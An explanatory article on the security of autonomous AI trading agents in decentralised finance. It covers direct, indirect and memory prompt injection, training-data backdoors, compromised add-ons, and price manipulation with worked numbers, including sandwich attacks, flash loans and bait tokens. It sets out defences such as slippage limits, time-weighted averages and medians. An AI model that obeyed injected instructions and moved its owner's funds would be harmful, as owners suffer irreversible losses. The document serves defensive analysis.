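# Security risks of autonomous AI trading agents in decentralised finance

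## How an autonomous trading agent works and where it can be attacked

An autonomous trading agent is a program that chooses and executes trades without a person approving each one. It reads prices, news and messages, decides on a trade and sends the order to a market. Since about 2024, developers have built many such agents around large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of them trade in decentralised finance (DeFi), where programs on a blockchain carry out the trading, lending and borrowing that banks and brokers handle elsewhere. Most of these agents' security problems arise because they hold money and act on text that strangers can write, in a system where nobody can reverse a completed payment.

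### Decentralised finance in outline

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions, and many computers each hold an identical copy. The computers follow a shared procedure to agree on which transactions come next, so no single operator can add or delete an entry. Ethereum is the best-known blockchain that also runs programs. Many trading agents operate on Solana and on Base, a network built on Ethereum.

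A blockchain account has a public address and a private key, which is a long secret number. Anyone who knows the key can produce digital signatures that approve transactions from the account. A wallet is the software or device that stores the key and signs with it. The network checks that a signature is valid but not who made it, so it accepts a thief's signature just as it accepts the owner's. The power to approve transactions, called signing authority, belongs to whoever controls the private key or a second key to which the owner has delegated some of that power.

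A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them according to fixed rules. The kind traders use most often is the liquidity pool, which holds two tokens and swaps one for the other at a price that depends on the ratio of its reserves. In the most common design, the product of the two reserves stays constant through every swap. For example, a pool with 100 ether and 300,000 units of a stablecoin (a token that tracks the dollar) has a price of 3,000 per ether and a product of 30 million. A buyer who removes 10 ether must raise the stablecoin reserve to 333,333 to keep the product the same, and so pays 33,333, or about 3,333 per ether before fees. The pool's price is then about 3,704. Because a large order in a small pool moves the price a long way, traders set a slippage limit, which is the worst price at which the trade may execute. If the price would be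 worse than the limit, the contract cancels the transaction.

Smart contracts cannot look up outside prices, so they depend on a price oracle, a service or contract that supplies prices to other contracts and to agents. Some oracles combine prices from many exchanges. Others report the price in a single pool, which a large order can change.

Reversing a confirmed transaction would take the agreement of most of the computers that keep the ledger. Ethereum's community agreed to this once, in 2016, after a theft from an investment fund called The DAO, but a minority refused and carried on with the old ledger. The issuers of some stablecoins can freeze stolen coins if they are told in time. Apart from such cases, the victim has no bank that can reverse the payment, so a manipulated agent can cause immediate and permanent losses, as Patlan, Sheng and colleagues point out in *Real AI Agents with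 Fake Memories* (2025).

### Fixed rules, forecasts and language models

Automated trading is much older than language models. A fixed-rule bot follows set instructions, such as selling if the price falls by five per cent, or buying in one pool and selling in another whenever the price gap exceeds the fees. A forecasting model learns from past records to predict a price or a return, and an ordinary program turns the forecast into orders. *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) quotes an executive at the exchange Coinbase as saying that algorithmic traders "have been using machine learning forever". A language-model agent takes in text as well as numbers and chooses among many kinds of action, including combinations that its builder never tried.

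These differences determine how each type of agent can be attacked. To exploit a fixed-rule bot, an attacker must move the few numbers it reads or find a flaw in its rules or code. A forecasting model has the same weaknesses, but its training data may also be corrupt, and a small change to an input may make its forecast wrong. An attacker can also try to manipulate a language-model agent with text written in ordinary language.

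*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of agents that buy, sell and pay, gives the narrowest useful definition of an autonomous financial agent. Such an agent runs on one or more language models, keeps assets or payment credentials between sessions, plans and executes transactions independently, needs no approval for each transaction, and interacts with outside systems such as exchanges. The definition excludes fixed-rule traders, "co-pilot" tools that wait for a person to confirm, and chatbots that only advise. *SoK* also grades autonomy from Level 0, where people take every action, to Level 3, where people set goals and constraints and the agent does the rest. It concentrates on Levels 2 and 3 because, in a supervised system, someone may still notice a strange order.

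A wallet lets a program transact without human approval. Developers often advertise this as making an agent autonomous, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that it is only automation, because a wallet adds nothing to the program's ability to judge for itself. The distinction is fair, but it does little to protect against theft, which requires only that the approval step be missing, however poor the agent's judgement.

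### How widely such agents trade

Figures from late 2026 show fast growth from a small base, though the clearest come from outside DeFi. Customers of the US broker Robinhood had opened more than 150,000 agentic accounts by late September, according to Ang. On the exchange Binance, automated trades made up 3.14% of volume in the week ending 19 October, according to a figure from Binance's own research arm in The Block's *Binance Intelligence*. Daily calls to Binance's interface for agents passed one million in mid-October, about 8.8 times the level a month earlier. *Grok Dominates Coinbase's AI Trading with a 60% Share* (Daodu, 2026) reports that a single model, Grok, drove about 60% of agent trading at Coinbase in mid-September. In a survey by the exchange MEXC, 84.8% of respondents had used AI, but only 6.5% would let it trade more than half their funds, according to EconoTimes' *MEXC Survey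 Finds 84.8% Used AI* (2026).

These companies stand between the agent and the market and can suspend an account or add controls, whereas a liquidity pool has no staff to do either. In November, Coinbase added trade limits and an automatic stop, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026).

The figures for DeFi itself are much less reliable. One possible measure is the number of agents with an identity registered under ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains by 13 May 2026. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and at least one service endpoint, an address where others could reach the agent. Most of the rest were placeholders.

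Projects that do run often do less than their branding suggests. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) examined ten prominent AI-branded investment projects in DeFi as of November 2025. Three actively traded with pooled money, two moved deposits among passive investments, and five gave advice or simulated trades. Even where a project published its blockchain addresses, the researchers could not tell whether software or a person had started a given transaction. They chose the ten for size and variety, so the proportions do not describe the whole market, and the sample predates the models of 2026.

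The amount of money under automated management is larger, though much of it has little to do with language models. MPost's *Cambrian Report* (2026) summarises a survey of live products which found that fixed, deterministic models still made most of the large allocation decisions in February 2026. ASPERN's *The autonomous share of capital*, a tracking site's running count, covered $12.23 billion in October, of which $4.65 billion was in vaults (contracts that pool deposits) where the site had detected automated execution. ASPERN warns that an automated manager need not be an AI system.

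A scheduled script and a language-model agent leave identical records on a blockchain, so nobody can count the language-model agents trading in DeFi from the ledger, and any single figure for their number deserves suspicion. Hodge (2026) met the same problem in *Who's Actually Paying?*, which measured payments rather than trades, made through x402, a protocol that software uses to pay for web services. After removing self-payments and other suspicious flows, Hodge estimated that agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining $25.6 million, depending on how strict a test was applied.

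### One decision, from data to signature

Suppose an owner tells an agent to keep half of a portfolio in ether and half in a stablecoin, and to sell early if bad news arrives. The agent repeats the same cycle every few minutes.

Software around the model first collects prices from an oracle or an exchange, the wallet's balances, recent headlines, and perhaps posts and replies on social media. It then searches the agent's memory for relevant records, such as earlier trades and conversations. It combines all of this with the owner's instructions and the builder's standing description of the agent's job in a single long text, the prompt.

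The model generates an answer from that text, which may include reasoning such as that ether has risen to 54% of the portfolio, there is little news, and the excess should be sold. The answer ends in a tool call, a structured request that names a function and specifies the token to sell, the amount, and the slippage limit. Many agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents use tools offered by other parties. Mao and colleagues describe MCP as the main interface through which financial agents get market data and execute trades.

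Ordinary code handles the remaining steps. The wallet software turns the request into a transaction, signs it with the private key and sends it to the network, where a pool executes the swap. The agent then saves a record of the trade in memory, which it can use in the next cycle. ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents, follows much the same order and, like many designs, does not give the model the private key.

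Hiding the key from the model prevents the model from leaking it. But if the model requests a transfer because it has read something false or malicious, the wallet software will sign that request like any other. Mao and colleagues note that in some other systems the model controls the key directly.

Academic designs tend to divide the reasoning among several model instances, with analysts and researchers reporting to a manager and a trader. They also tend to stop before signing a transaction. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined the released code of seven published designs and found no path for executing orders in any of them. An attack on such a design can change a decision or produce a simulated loss, but it does not show that money would have left a wallet.

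### The agent's context and what each attack changes

Patlan and colleagues give a compact description of what the model has to go on. At time t the agent's context is

cₜ = (pₜ, dₜ, k, hₜ)

Here p is the prompts from users, d is external data such as prices and web pages, k is fixed knowledge, and h is the stored history of interactions. The model M takes a context cₜ and assigns a probability, P(a | cₜ), to each possible sequence of actions a. In the formula, the agent carries out the most probable sequence. This alters the next context, because a trade changes the data and is recorded in the history.

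The formula assumes that the model always takes the most probable choice. Deployed models often pick at random according to the probabilities, so the same attack may work on one run and fail on the next. Experimenters therefore repeat an attack many times and report an attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the attack changed the agent's action in a way the study counts as success.

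An attacker, in this scheme, adds some content δ to the context so that a harmful action, one outside the set that the context legitimately allows, becomes probable. Patlan and colleagues sort the possibilities by the part that δ enters:

- Direct prompt injection changes p. The attacker sends the agent an instruction as though from a user, and the context becomes (p ⊕ δ, d, k, h), where ⊕ means "with this inserted".
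- Indirect prompt injection changes d. The instruction sits in a web page, a post or a tool's reply that the agent fetches, giving (p, d ⊕ δ, k, h).
- Memory injection changes h, giving (p, d, k, h ⊕ δ). An attacker with access to the stored records can edit them. An attacker without it can plant text in an earlier exchange and let the agent file it away, which makes this route far easier to come by.

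The boundary between p and d is less clear in practice than in the notation. An agent that takes requests from replies on social media has no clear way to tell a user from a passer-by. The model also receives all four inputs as one text, and whether it treats a fetched web page as information or as an instruction depends on its training and on how the builder has marked the parts of that text.

The same notation can also describe attacks beyond these three. In information injection, false news also enters through d, but as evidence rather than as an instruction. A fabricated report that an exchange has stopped withdrawals contains no command for a filter to catch, and an agent that sells because of it is still following its owner's wishes. Price manipulation also enters through d, but the data are accurate because the pool is quoting the distorted price, so confirming that the feed copied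 it correctly does not help. An adversarial example is an input in d that the attacker has changed slightly, perhaps by a few characters in a headline, so that M gives a wrong answer.

Training-data poisoning changes M without altering any of the four parts of the context. If the poisoned records plant a backdoor, M behaves normally until a trigger chosen by the attacker appears in p or d. A compromised supplier can affect almost any part of the system. A skill, which is an add-on package of instructions and code, can add text to k, which none of the three injection attacks changes. A model router, which passes the agent's requests to a language model and returns the replies, can rewrite the context on the way out or the tool call on the way back.

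The formula does not cover theft of a private key. A thief with the key can sign a transaction that the network will accept, and the agent may not detect the loss until it next checks its balance.

Damage often appears far from the point of entry, and Mao and colleagues built their catalogue of attacks around this fact. They listed the layers of a financial agent system, from reasoning and tools through custody of keys to settlement and oracles. For each ordered pair of layers, they asked whether a compromise in the first could cause harm in the second while bypassing the second layer's own defences. They identified 12 attack vectors, and mark a few as speculative because they lack direct evidence. In the plainest case, a prompt injection leads to a token transfer even though the signature check works as designed.

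### Attack classes by access

Sorting attacks by what the attacker must be able to do is more practical for a defender. An unauthorised transfer looks much the same on the ledger whether it began with a public post or a stolen key, but the two need different fixes.

| The attacker must be able to | Attack classes | Part affected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade in a market the agent watches | Price manipulation | d | A large order pushes a small pool's price up before the agent buys |
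| Post publicly | Information injection, adversarial examples in text, indirect prompt injection | d | A false headline about an exchange's solvency |
| Message the agent | Direct prompt injection | p, and h if the agent stores the message | A stranger's message asks for a transfer |
| Write to its memory | Memory injection | h | A false record of the owner's usual payment address |
| Contribute training data | Training-data poisoning, including backdoors | M | Crafted records in a public dataset |
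| Supply a component | Compromised skill, tool, data feed or model router | k, d, the model's replies or the tool call | An add-on that carries hidden instructions |
| Hold a credential | Theft by private key, misuse of an API key | None; the attacker acts in the agent's place | A thief signs a withdrawal |

An API key, in the last row, is a secret code that lets a program use an account or service. A stolen key may allow trading but not withdrawals, depending on its permissions. This limits what the thief can do but doesn't make the account safe.

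A real attack can span more than one row of the table. For example, an attacker with only a social-media account can add an entry to h by publishing a post with an instruction that the agent stores. Wang and Saxena add a case that the table omits, in which a compromised agent becomes an attacker itself. Whoever controls the agent's decisions can make it trade and post, and other agents will read the results.

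### Two meanings of "data poisoning"

In machine learning, "data poisoning" usually means corrupting the data a model learns from, but in writing about agents it often means feeding false or malicious material to a finished model while it works. Patlan and colleagues use "poison" in the second sense when they describe attackers who "poison external data sources" with instructions. Wang and Saxena distinguish source poisoning, which targets the information an agent reads, from model poisoning, which targets the model.

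Confusing poisoned training data with false live data can lead an operator to apply the wrong fix. Someone who poisons training data must act before the model is trained, possibly months before any trade, and every copy of the model then carries the effect. To remove it, the operator has to retrain or replace the model; cleaning up the news feed will not help. False live data works even against a model trained on clean data. Its influence ends when somebody corrects the source, except for the trades already made and whatever the agent saved to memory. Papers on the two attacks may both have "poisoning" in the title, but an experiment on one is poor evidence about the other.

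A third usage, knowledge-base poisoning, refers to planting documents in a collection that the agent searches for facts. This belongs with false live data because the model stays unchanged, although the planted document may stay in the collection for a long time. The distinction between false live data and poisoned training data does not hold for a forecasting system that regularly retrains on recent market records, because a false price that misleads the model today may be part of its training data next week.

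## Price manipulation aimed at automated traders

In price manipulation, an attacker misleads an agent by buying or selling real tokens to move the price in a market the agent watches. The agent receives the new price correctly, and the price is accurate in that anyone could briefly trade at it. But it is unrepresentative, because one party's orders produced it and it will not last. The attacker profits when the agent trades at the distorted price, or when a contract lends money based on it.

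### Moved markets and false feeds

People often call any bad price "oracle manipulation", but a false price feed is a different failure from a manipulated market. When a feed is false, the agent receives a number that is not the price in any market, because someone has taken control of the oracle or its builders made a mistake. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) reports that the lending protocol Moonwell lost $1.78 million to such a mistake. Faulty oracle code, which the language model Claude Opus 4.6 had co-written, drastically undervalued a token called cbETH, although nobody had moved the token's market. The error set off mass liquidations, which are forced sales of the collateral that borrowers have pledged.

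*A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026) describes attacks that keep an oracle's computers from reporting prices on time. The price on the blockchain then falls behind the market, and someone can trade on the difference.

An investigator can distinguish a manipulated market from a false price feed by checking whether anyone traded at the reported price. If someone did, the feed worked, and securing it better would not have prevented the loss. The oracle company Chainlink similarly explains in *market manipulation vs oracle exploits* that a protocol can be at risk even when its oracle works correctly, because the attacker has manipulated the underlying market. Chainlink has a commercial interest in making this distinction, but it is valid. Market manipulation also does not require a flaw in the agent's model, whereas fooling a forecaster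 with small input changes does.

### The constant-product example

With x and y standing for a pool's two reserves, the constant-product rule is

x · y = k

where k is fixed, leaving fees aside. The quoted price of the first token is y/x. A trader who pays in an amount Δy receives Δx = x · Δy / (y + Δy).

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH (ether) and 2,000,000 USDC, a dollar stablecoin. The quoted price is 2,000 USDC per ETH, and k, the product of the two reserves, is 2 billion. An agent is about to spend 100,000 USDC on ETH, but an attacker first buys ETH with 2,000,000 USDC. This doubles the USDC reserve, so the ETH reserve must halve to keep k constant, and the price quadruples.

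| Step | ETH in pool | USDC in pool | Quoted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Attacker buys 500 ETH | 500 | 4,000,000 | 8,000 |
| Agent spends 100,000 USDC, gets 12.2 ETH | 487.8 | 4,100,000 | 8,405 |
| Attacker sells 500 ETH | 987.8 | 2,024,691 | 2,050 |

Without the attacker, the agent would have received 47.6 ETH. The attacker put in 2,000,000 USDC and took out 2,075,309, a gain of about 75,300. At the outside price of 2,000 USDC per ETH, the agent's 12.2 ETH are worth about 24,400 USDC, so it has lost about 75,600. The difference of about 300 USDC between the agent's loss and the attacker's gain stays in the pool and benefits the people who supplied its reserves.

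Many pools charge a 0.3% fee on what a trader pays in and keep it in their reserves. With this fee, the attacker gets 499.2 ETH for the same 2,000,000 USDC, and the agent gets 12.18 ETH instead of the 47.48 it would get without the attack. The attacker's sale returns 2,069,075 USDC, which reduces the gain to about 69,100. If the agent never traded, buying and selling back would cost the attacker about 6,000 USDC, so a push of this size is profitable only against orders above roughly 8,000 USDC. Against smaller orders, the attacker would use a smaller push. The network's transaction charges are extra.

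The attacker also has to know which way the agent will trade. An agent that buys when prices rise loses money when the attacker pushes the price up, and one that sells at a set loss can lose money when the attacker pushes it down. But an agent that rebalances a portfolio sells whatever has gone up. If it sold ETH into this pool at 8,000, it would do so at the attacker's expense. An agent with fixed rules is easy to predict, particularly when its past trades are on a public ledger. A language model's choices are harder to predict, though an agent that has reacted the same way twenty times will probably do so again.

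### Sandwich attacks

One example is the sandwich attack, in which bots place large trades before and after another user's transaction and sell as soon as the price has risen (Insurance Journal, 2025). This is possible on Ethereum because transactions usually wait in a public queue, the mempool, before they enter a block. Bots scan the queue for large purchases, and a bot that finds one pays to have its own purchase placed just before it and its sale just after.

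Price manipulation can target human traders as well as automated ones, but AI agents are convenient victims because they trade often and nobody checks each quote before the wallet signs the transaction. An agent's owner can hide orders from bots that scan the public queue by sending them through a private channel, provided that the channel's operator is honest and its software is sound.

### Flash loans

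The attacker in the example needed 2 million USDC. A flash loan can supply that sum to someone who has almost no money. It requires no collateral because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction. If the repayment fails, the network cancels the whole transaction, including the loan.

Most uses of flash loans are not attacks. *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi* (2025), a literature review, gives the example of an arbitrageur who borrows to trade on a price gap between two exchanges, repays the loan and keeps the difference. It also cites Cao and colleagues, who counted nine attacks between February and December 2020 in which flash loans helped take $49.58 million from DeFi protocols.

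The usual target is a contract that reads a price and acts on it immediately. Suppose a lending contract takes its ETH price from the pool above and lends up to 75% of the collateral's value. The attacker borrows 2 million USDC in a flash loan, buys 500 ETH from the pool, which drives the price to 8,000, and pledges the ETH as collateral. The lending contract values it at 4 million and pays out 3 million. The attacker repays the flash loan, keeps 1 million and abandons the collateral. The 500 ETH are worth 1 million outside this pool, so the lender has lost 2 million. The other million goes to whoever next sells ETH to the overpriced pool. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework* points out that completing the attack in one transaction also avoids the risk of prices changing between blocks.

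A flash loan must be repaid within the transaction that borrows it, which limits what it can do to a trading agent. The agent signs its own transaction, and the attacker cannot insert it into the middle of the loan transaction. By the time the agent checks the pool again, the price is back to normal. Sandwiching an agent therefore takes money that the attacker can hold for longer than one transaction. The exception is an agent or vault whose trade anyone can trigger by calling a public function, because the attacker's transaction can then make the call while the price is distorted. Otherwise the danger is indirect, because an attacker could use a flash loan to empty a lender where the agent has deposited funds.

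An attacker can also use a flash loan to borrow votes. *Defending the Peg* (2026), a paper on protecting stablecoins, describes an attacker borrowing a protocol's governance tokens, passing a malicious proposal and executing it before repaying the loan. The paper proposes a compulsory delay between a vote and its execution, which blocks the attack because a flash loan must be repaid before the delay ends.

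### Mango Markets

In the best-known case of price manipulation in decentralised finance, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform on Solana, in October 2022. He did not need a flash loan. He traded with himself in perpetuals (futures contracts with no expiry date) on the platform's own token, MNGO, and bought MNGO on the outside exchanges that supplied the platform's price. As MNGO rose, so did the value of the perpetuals, and Mango's contracts let him borrow other customers' deposits against them. Eisenberg called it a "successful and legal trading strategy".

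A jury disagreed in 2024 and convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the first two convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, and acquitted Eisenberg of the third. The Justice Department then had to decide whether to retry him on the first two charges, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported.

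The acquittal depended on the platform's automatic valuation of collateral, which is also the feature that defines the attack. Wire fraud requires a false statement, and the government argued that Eisenberg had implied the collateral was valuable by pressing "borrow". The judge answered that the platform had measured the collateral's actual value automatically, "so he didn't represent anything untrue". Mango also had no terms of service, and the judge saw no evidence that its "borrow" function carried a duty to repay. The ruling did not declare the trading lawful. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the court judged the purchases on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, and Mango's lack of rules did not help Eisenberg on that issue.

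Prosecutors appealed the acquittal. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, they argued in a brief of 22 December 2025 that the judge had ignored Mango's user guide, which told borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts above a minimum level of health. They also compared Mango's code to the software banks use to approve loans. Another judge in the same court still relied on the acquittal in November 2026.

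Thinly traded collateral has continued to cause such losses. In March 2026 an attacker pushed up the price of a token called THE and borrowed against it on the lending platform Venus, leaving $2.15 million in bad debt. On 22 July a Bitcoin-backed stablecoin lost more than 99% of its value after an oracle manipulation, according to *Exploits Targeting External Dependencies Have Cost DeFi Over $630 Million in 2026* (Albert, 2026). The $630 million also includes losses from other failures, such as compromised checks on transfers between blockchains.

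### Bait for trading bots

Attackers can stage trades to lure bots that search for profitable trades or copy other traders. In the simplest version, the attacker creates a token, trades it back and forth between their own wallets until its trading record looks successful, and sells to the bots that follow. Because the attacker controls the token's market, they don't need to move the price in an established one. Some bait tokens contain code that lets anyone buy but only the creator sell.

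A more elaborate trap caught jaredfromsubway.eth, one of Ethereum's busiest sandwich bots, in June 2026. The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* reported the loss. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order.) The security firm Blockaid found that over several weeks the attacker had deployed 66 counterfeit tokens imitating USDC, USDT (another dollar stablecoin) and WETH (a tradable form of ether). The attacker paired them in fake liquidity pools, which the bot's software mistook for ordinary opportunities.

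To trade through the fake pools, the bot had to give the attacker's contracts an approval, a standing permission to spend its real tokens. In small early trades the contracts used up each approval as expected, and the bot made small profits. Later approvals remained open, and the attacker used them to take 1,474.58 WETH, about 2.87 million USDC and roughly 2 million USDT in a single transaction. Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot* reports that the luring itself lasted almost one hundred blocks, or about 20 minutes. Blockaid ruled out a stolen key and a flaw in any widely used protocol; the bot had signed the approvals itself while pursuing profitable trades.

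Two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, used a different bait in April 2023 and took about $25 million from three traders' sandwich bots. BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* describes how they did it. The brothers ran validators, the computers that take turns adding blocks to Ethereum. When one of their validators was due to add the next block, they offered eight purchases of thinly traded tokens as bait. The bots prepared to buy before the brothers and sell after them. Normally, an intermediary called a relay keeps a block's contents secret until the validator signs a promise to publish the block unchanged. A flaw in one relay's signature check let the brothers see the contents early. They built a second block that kept the bots' purchases but replaced the brothers' own purchases with large sales. The bots paid inflated prices for tokens that were then almost worthless.

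A jury could not agree on a verdict in November 2025, and on 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) explains that the judge relied on the Eisenberg ruling and found no material misrepresentation, because the bait transactions contained no promise to the bots. Prosecutors had argued at a hearing earlier that year, covered in DL News' *Court dispatch*, that nearly every step was a trick aimed at those particular bots. Clarke did not dispute that the scheme may have frustrated the purpose of the software, but her opinion, quoted in Protos' *Code is Law*, described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

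The decision covers only the charges in that case, and Steptoe suggests that binding terms of use might have brought the facts closer to conventional market fraud. For now, if an agent trades on a manipulated price in a market without such terms, its owner has little reason to expect US fraud law to help.

### Slippage limits

The standard protection against a sandwich attack is a slippage limit, which is only as reliable as the reference price used to set it. Suppose the agent in the example gets a quote from the pool after the attacker has bought. The quote is 12.2 ETH, the agent allows 1% slippage and sets a minimum of 12.07 ETH, and the trade goes through. The limit protects the agent if the price worsens after the quote, but not from the manipulation already reflected in the quote.

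With a quote taken before the attacker's purchase, the agent would have demanded about 47.1 ETH and the contract would have cancelled the order. An agent cannot tell from the pool alone whether its quote came before or after such a purchase, so it needs a price from outside the pool. At an outside price of 2,000 USDC per ETH, 100,000 USDC should buy 50 ETH, less about 5% because the agent's own order moves the price. The agent might therefore demand at least 47 ETH.

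Even then, the limit only caps the loss. The attacker can spend about 13,400 USDC to buy just enough ETH to bring the agent's share down to exactly 47. The attack yields about 1,360 USDC before fees, compared with 75,300 against the unprotected agent. A tighter limit reduces the attacker's profit but also cancels more honest orders when the market moves quickly.

### Averages over time

One possible outside reference is the same pool's past. A time-weighted average price, or TWAP, weights each price by how long it lasted. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so a 30-minute average covers 150 blocks. If the price is 2,000 for 149 of them and 8,000 for one, the arithmetic average is

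(149 × 2,000 + 8,000) / 150 = 2,040

A fourfold price increase has moved the average by 2%, though it would move the geometric average that some pools use by 0.9%. In the usual design, a flash loan does not move the average at all because only the price at the end of each block counts.

To double the average in one block, the attacker would have to raise the price to 151 times its normal level, which would take about 22.6 million USDC in the example pool. The attacker could instead hold the fourfold price for 50 blocks, or ten minutes, but other traders would be selling ETH into the pool throughout. Reaching the fourfold price means paying 2 million USDC for 500 ETH worth 1 million elsewhere, and the first trader to sell into the inflated pool can collect the difference. Even the 2% shift may therefore cost up to 1 million USDC. An attacker who controls two blocks in a row can avoid much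 of that cost by selling before anyone else does.

These costs depend on the size of the pool. In a pool with only 20,000 USDC, the same fourfold push puts 10,000 USDC at risk instead of a million. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026), a paper on credit risk in DeFi, credits Angeris and Chitra (2020) with showing formally that an average's resistance to manipulation depends on the pool's liquidity and the cost of displacing its price, and that under some conditions an attack cannot be profitable. *Defending the Peg* tested a TWAP combined with several price sources and found that short-term manipulation no longer affected the oracle's price immediately, but a lasting distortion will still affect the average.

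This protection makes the average slow to reflect real price changes. Suppose ETH falls from 2,000 to 1,600 and stays there. The 30-minute average is still 1,933 after five minutes and 1,800 after fifteen, and it reaches 1,600 only after the full 30 minutes. An agent trying to sell on bad news, with a slippage limit 3% below the average, would demand 1,875 at the five-minute mark and have every order cancelled while the market traded at 1,600. A lender using the same average would continue to lend too much against ETH. Shortening the window to five minutes reduces the delay, but one block at four times the price then raises the average by 12%. *Vault as a credit instrument* scores delay and manipulation as separate sources of oracle error, either of which can cause losses for depositors.

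### Medians of several sources

A median of several price sources responds to a real crash as fast as the sources do. If three sources report 2,000, 2,003 and 8,000, their mean is 4,001 but their median is 2,003. An attacker would have to move two of the three markets to shift the median far, which would be enormously expensive for ether.

The sources must be independent for this to work. Three data services that all read the same pool provide only one independent price. The defence is weakest for the small tokens that attackers prefer, because such a token may trade in only two or three places, all with little liquidity. Eisenberg bought MNGO on several exchanges, so comparing their prices would not have exposed the false value. It is safer to refuse small tokens as collateral, or to use spending caps to limit how much of them the agent may hold.

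An agent can also combine the methods, trading only when the pool's current price is close to both a median and a recent average. An attacker can exploit this check to do harm more cheaply, because moving the pool's price for a few blocks stops the agent from trading. Missing a trade is usually better than trading at a manipulated price, unless the agent urgently needs to sell.

These price checks would not have prevented the loss to jaredfromsubway's owner. The counterfeits imitated tokens whose outside prices were normal, and the loss came through spending permissions. The relevant precautions are to identify a token by its contract address instead of its name, approve only the amount a trade needs, and revoke any remaining permission afterwards.

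### The $45 million claim

Industry blogs have circulated an account of a much larger loss, supposedly suffered by AI agents. In *The $45M AI Agent Exploit That Changed DeFi Security Forever*, an April 2026 post on a blockchain infrastructure company's site, Noda wrote that attackers had manipulated prices in thinly traded pairs, predicted how AI trading agents would respond, and set off a chain of trades that drained more than $45 million from several pools within minutes.

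Each step is possible in principle, but the post doesn't name a protocol, victim, date or transaction, or link the figure to any investigation. It is also unclear who did what, because the first sentence describes an AI agent draining the money from DeFi protocols, while the later account describes outside attackers exploiting several agents. *AI Agents Expose Critical Crypto Wallet Security Gaps* repeats the number, but as the amount "reportedly lost" in 2026 through weaknesses in AI agent infrastructure, which sounds more like a total for several incidents than a single theft.

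The $45 million figure may be the sum of two other losses listed in Noda's post, about $40 million at Step Finance and $5 million at Makina Finance, though the match could be a coincidence. If it is the sum, most of it has nothing to do with price manipulation, since the post attributes the Step Finance loss to excessive permissions. The Makina attackers did manipulate a pool's price, in combination with flash loans, but from the post's description, the victim need not have been an AI agent.

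No primary source appears to support the claimed theft of $45 million from public liquidity pools. That counts against the claim, because such a theft would leave transactions that anyone could examine. Blockaid published a detailed account of the jaredfromsubway loss, which was one-sixth as large. Estimates of what AI agents have lost should exclude the $45 million until someone produces comparable records.

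The documented losses hit lending contracts and fixed-rule bots, which Mao and colleagues do not count as autonomous financial agents. A language-model agent that buys from the same pools is subject to the same pricing formulas, but none of these cases shows such an agent losing money to a manipulated price.

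## Altered inputs and poisoned training data

An attacker who cannot afford to move a price very far may still be able to exploit the model that uses it, either by altering the model's inputs while the agent is trading or by poisoning its training data. An agent whose model was trained on poisoned data can make bad trades even when prices are accurate. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) likewise separates attacks that take effect within a single model call from those whose payload is in the model's weights or training data.

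### Adversarial examples

To turn an input x into an adversarial example for a model f, the attacker looks for a small change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the largest change the attacker expects to go unnoticed. In a targeted attack, the condition is f(x + δ) = y, where y is an answer the attacker chooses, such as "the price will rise".

Such small changes can work because the attacker coordinates them. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 6,000 prices by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are all the same size, but some are positive and some are negative. If an attacker moves every price slightly in the direction that raises the total, the 6,000 small effects add together. Random movements of the same size mostly cancel, and typically add up to only about 77 (√6,000) times one small effect. The coordinated change is therefore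 about 77 times as strong as the noise, so a model that performs well on noisy prices may still be easy to manipulate.

### Attacks through the order book

Researchers who attack image classifiers can usually edit any pixel, but a trader cannot edit a market's data directly. Stock exchanges, and some decentralised ones, keep an order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. An attacker can alter it only by placing orders. These tie up capital, and another trader may accept one, leaving the attacker with an unwanted position.

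Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, built these constraints into a simulation with Nasdaq data from September and October 2019. Their models read one minute of price data for Ford, General Electric or Nvidia, in 6,000 steps, and predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same ten seconds later. At each step the input was a size-weighted average of the ten best buying prices and the ten best selling prices:

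SWA = Σ pᵢsᵢ / Σ sᵢ

where pᵢ is a price and sᵢ the number of shares on offer at it. An order that nobody has accepted still adds to sᵢ, so it shifts the average without any trade taking place.

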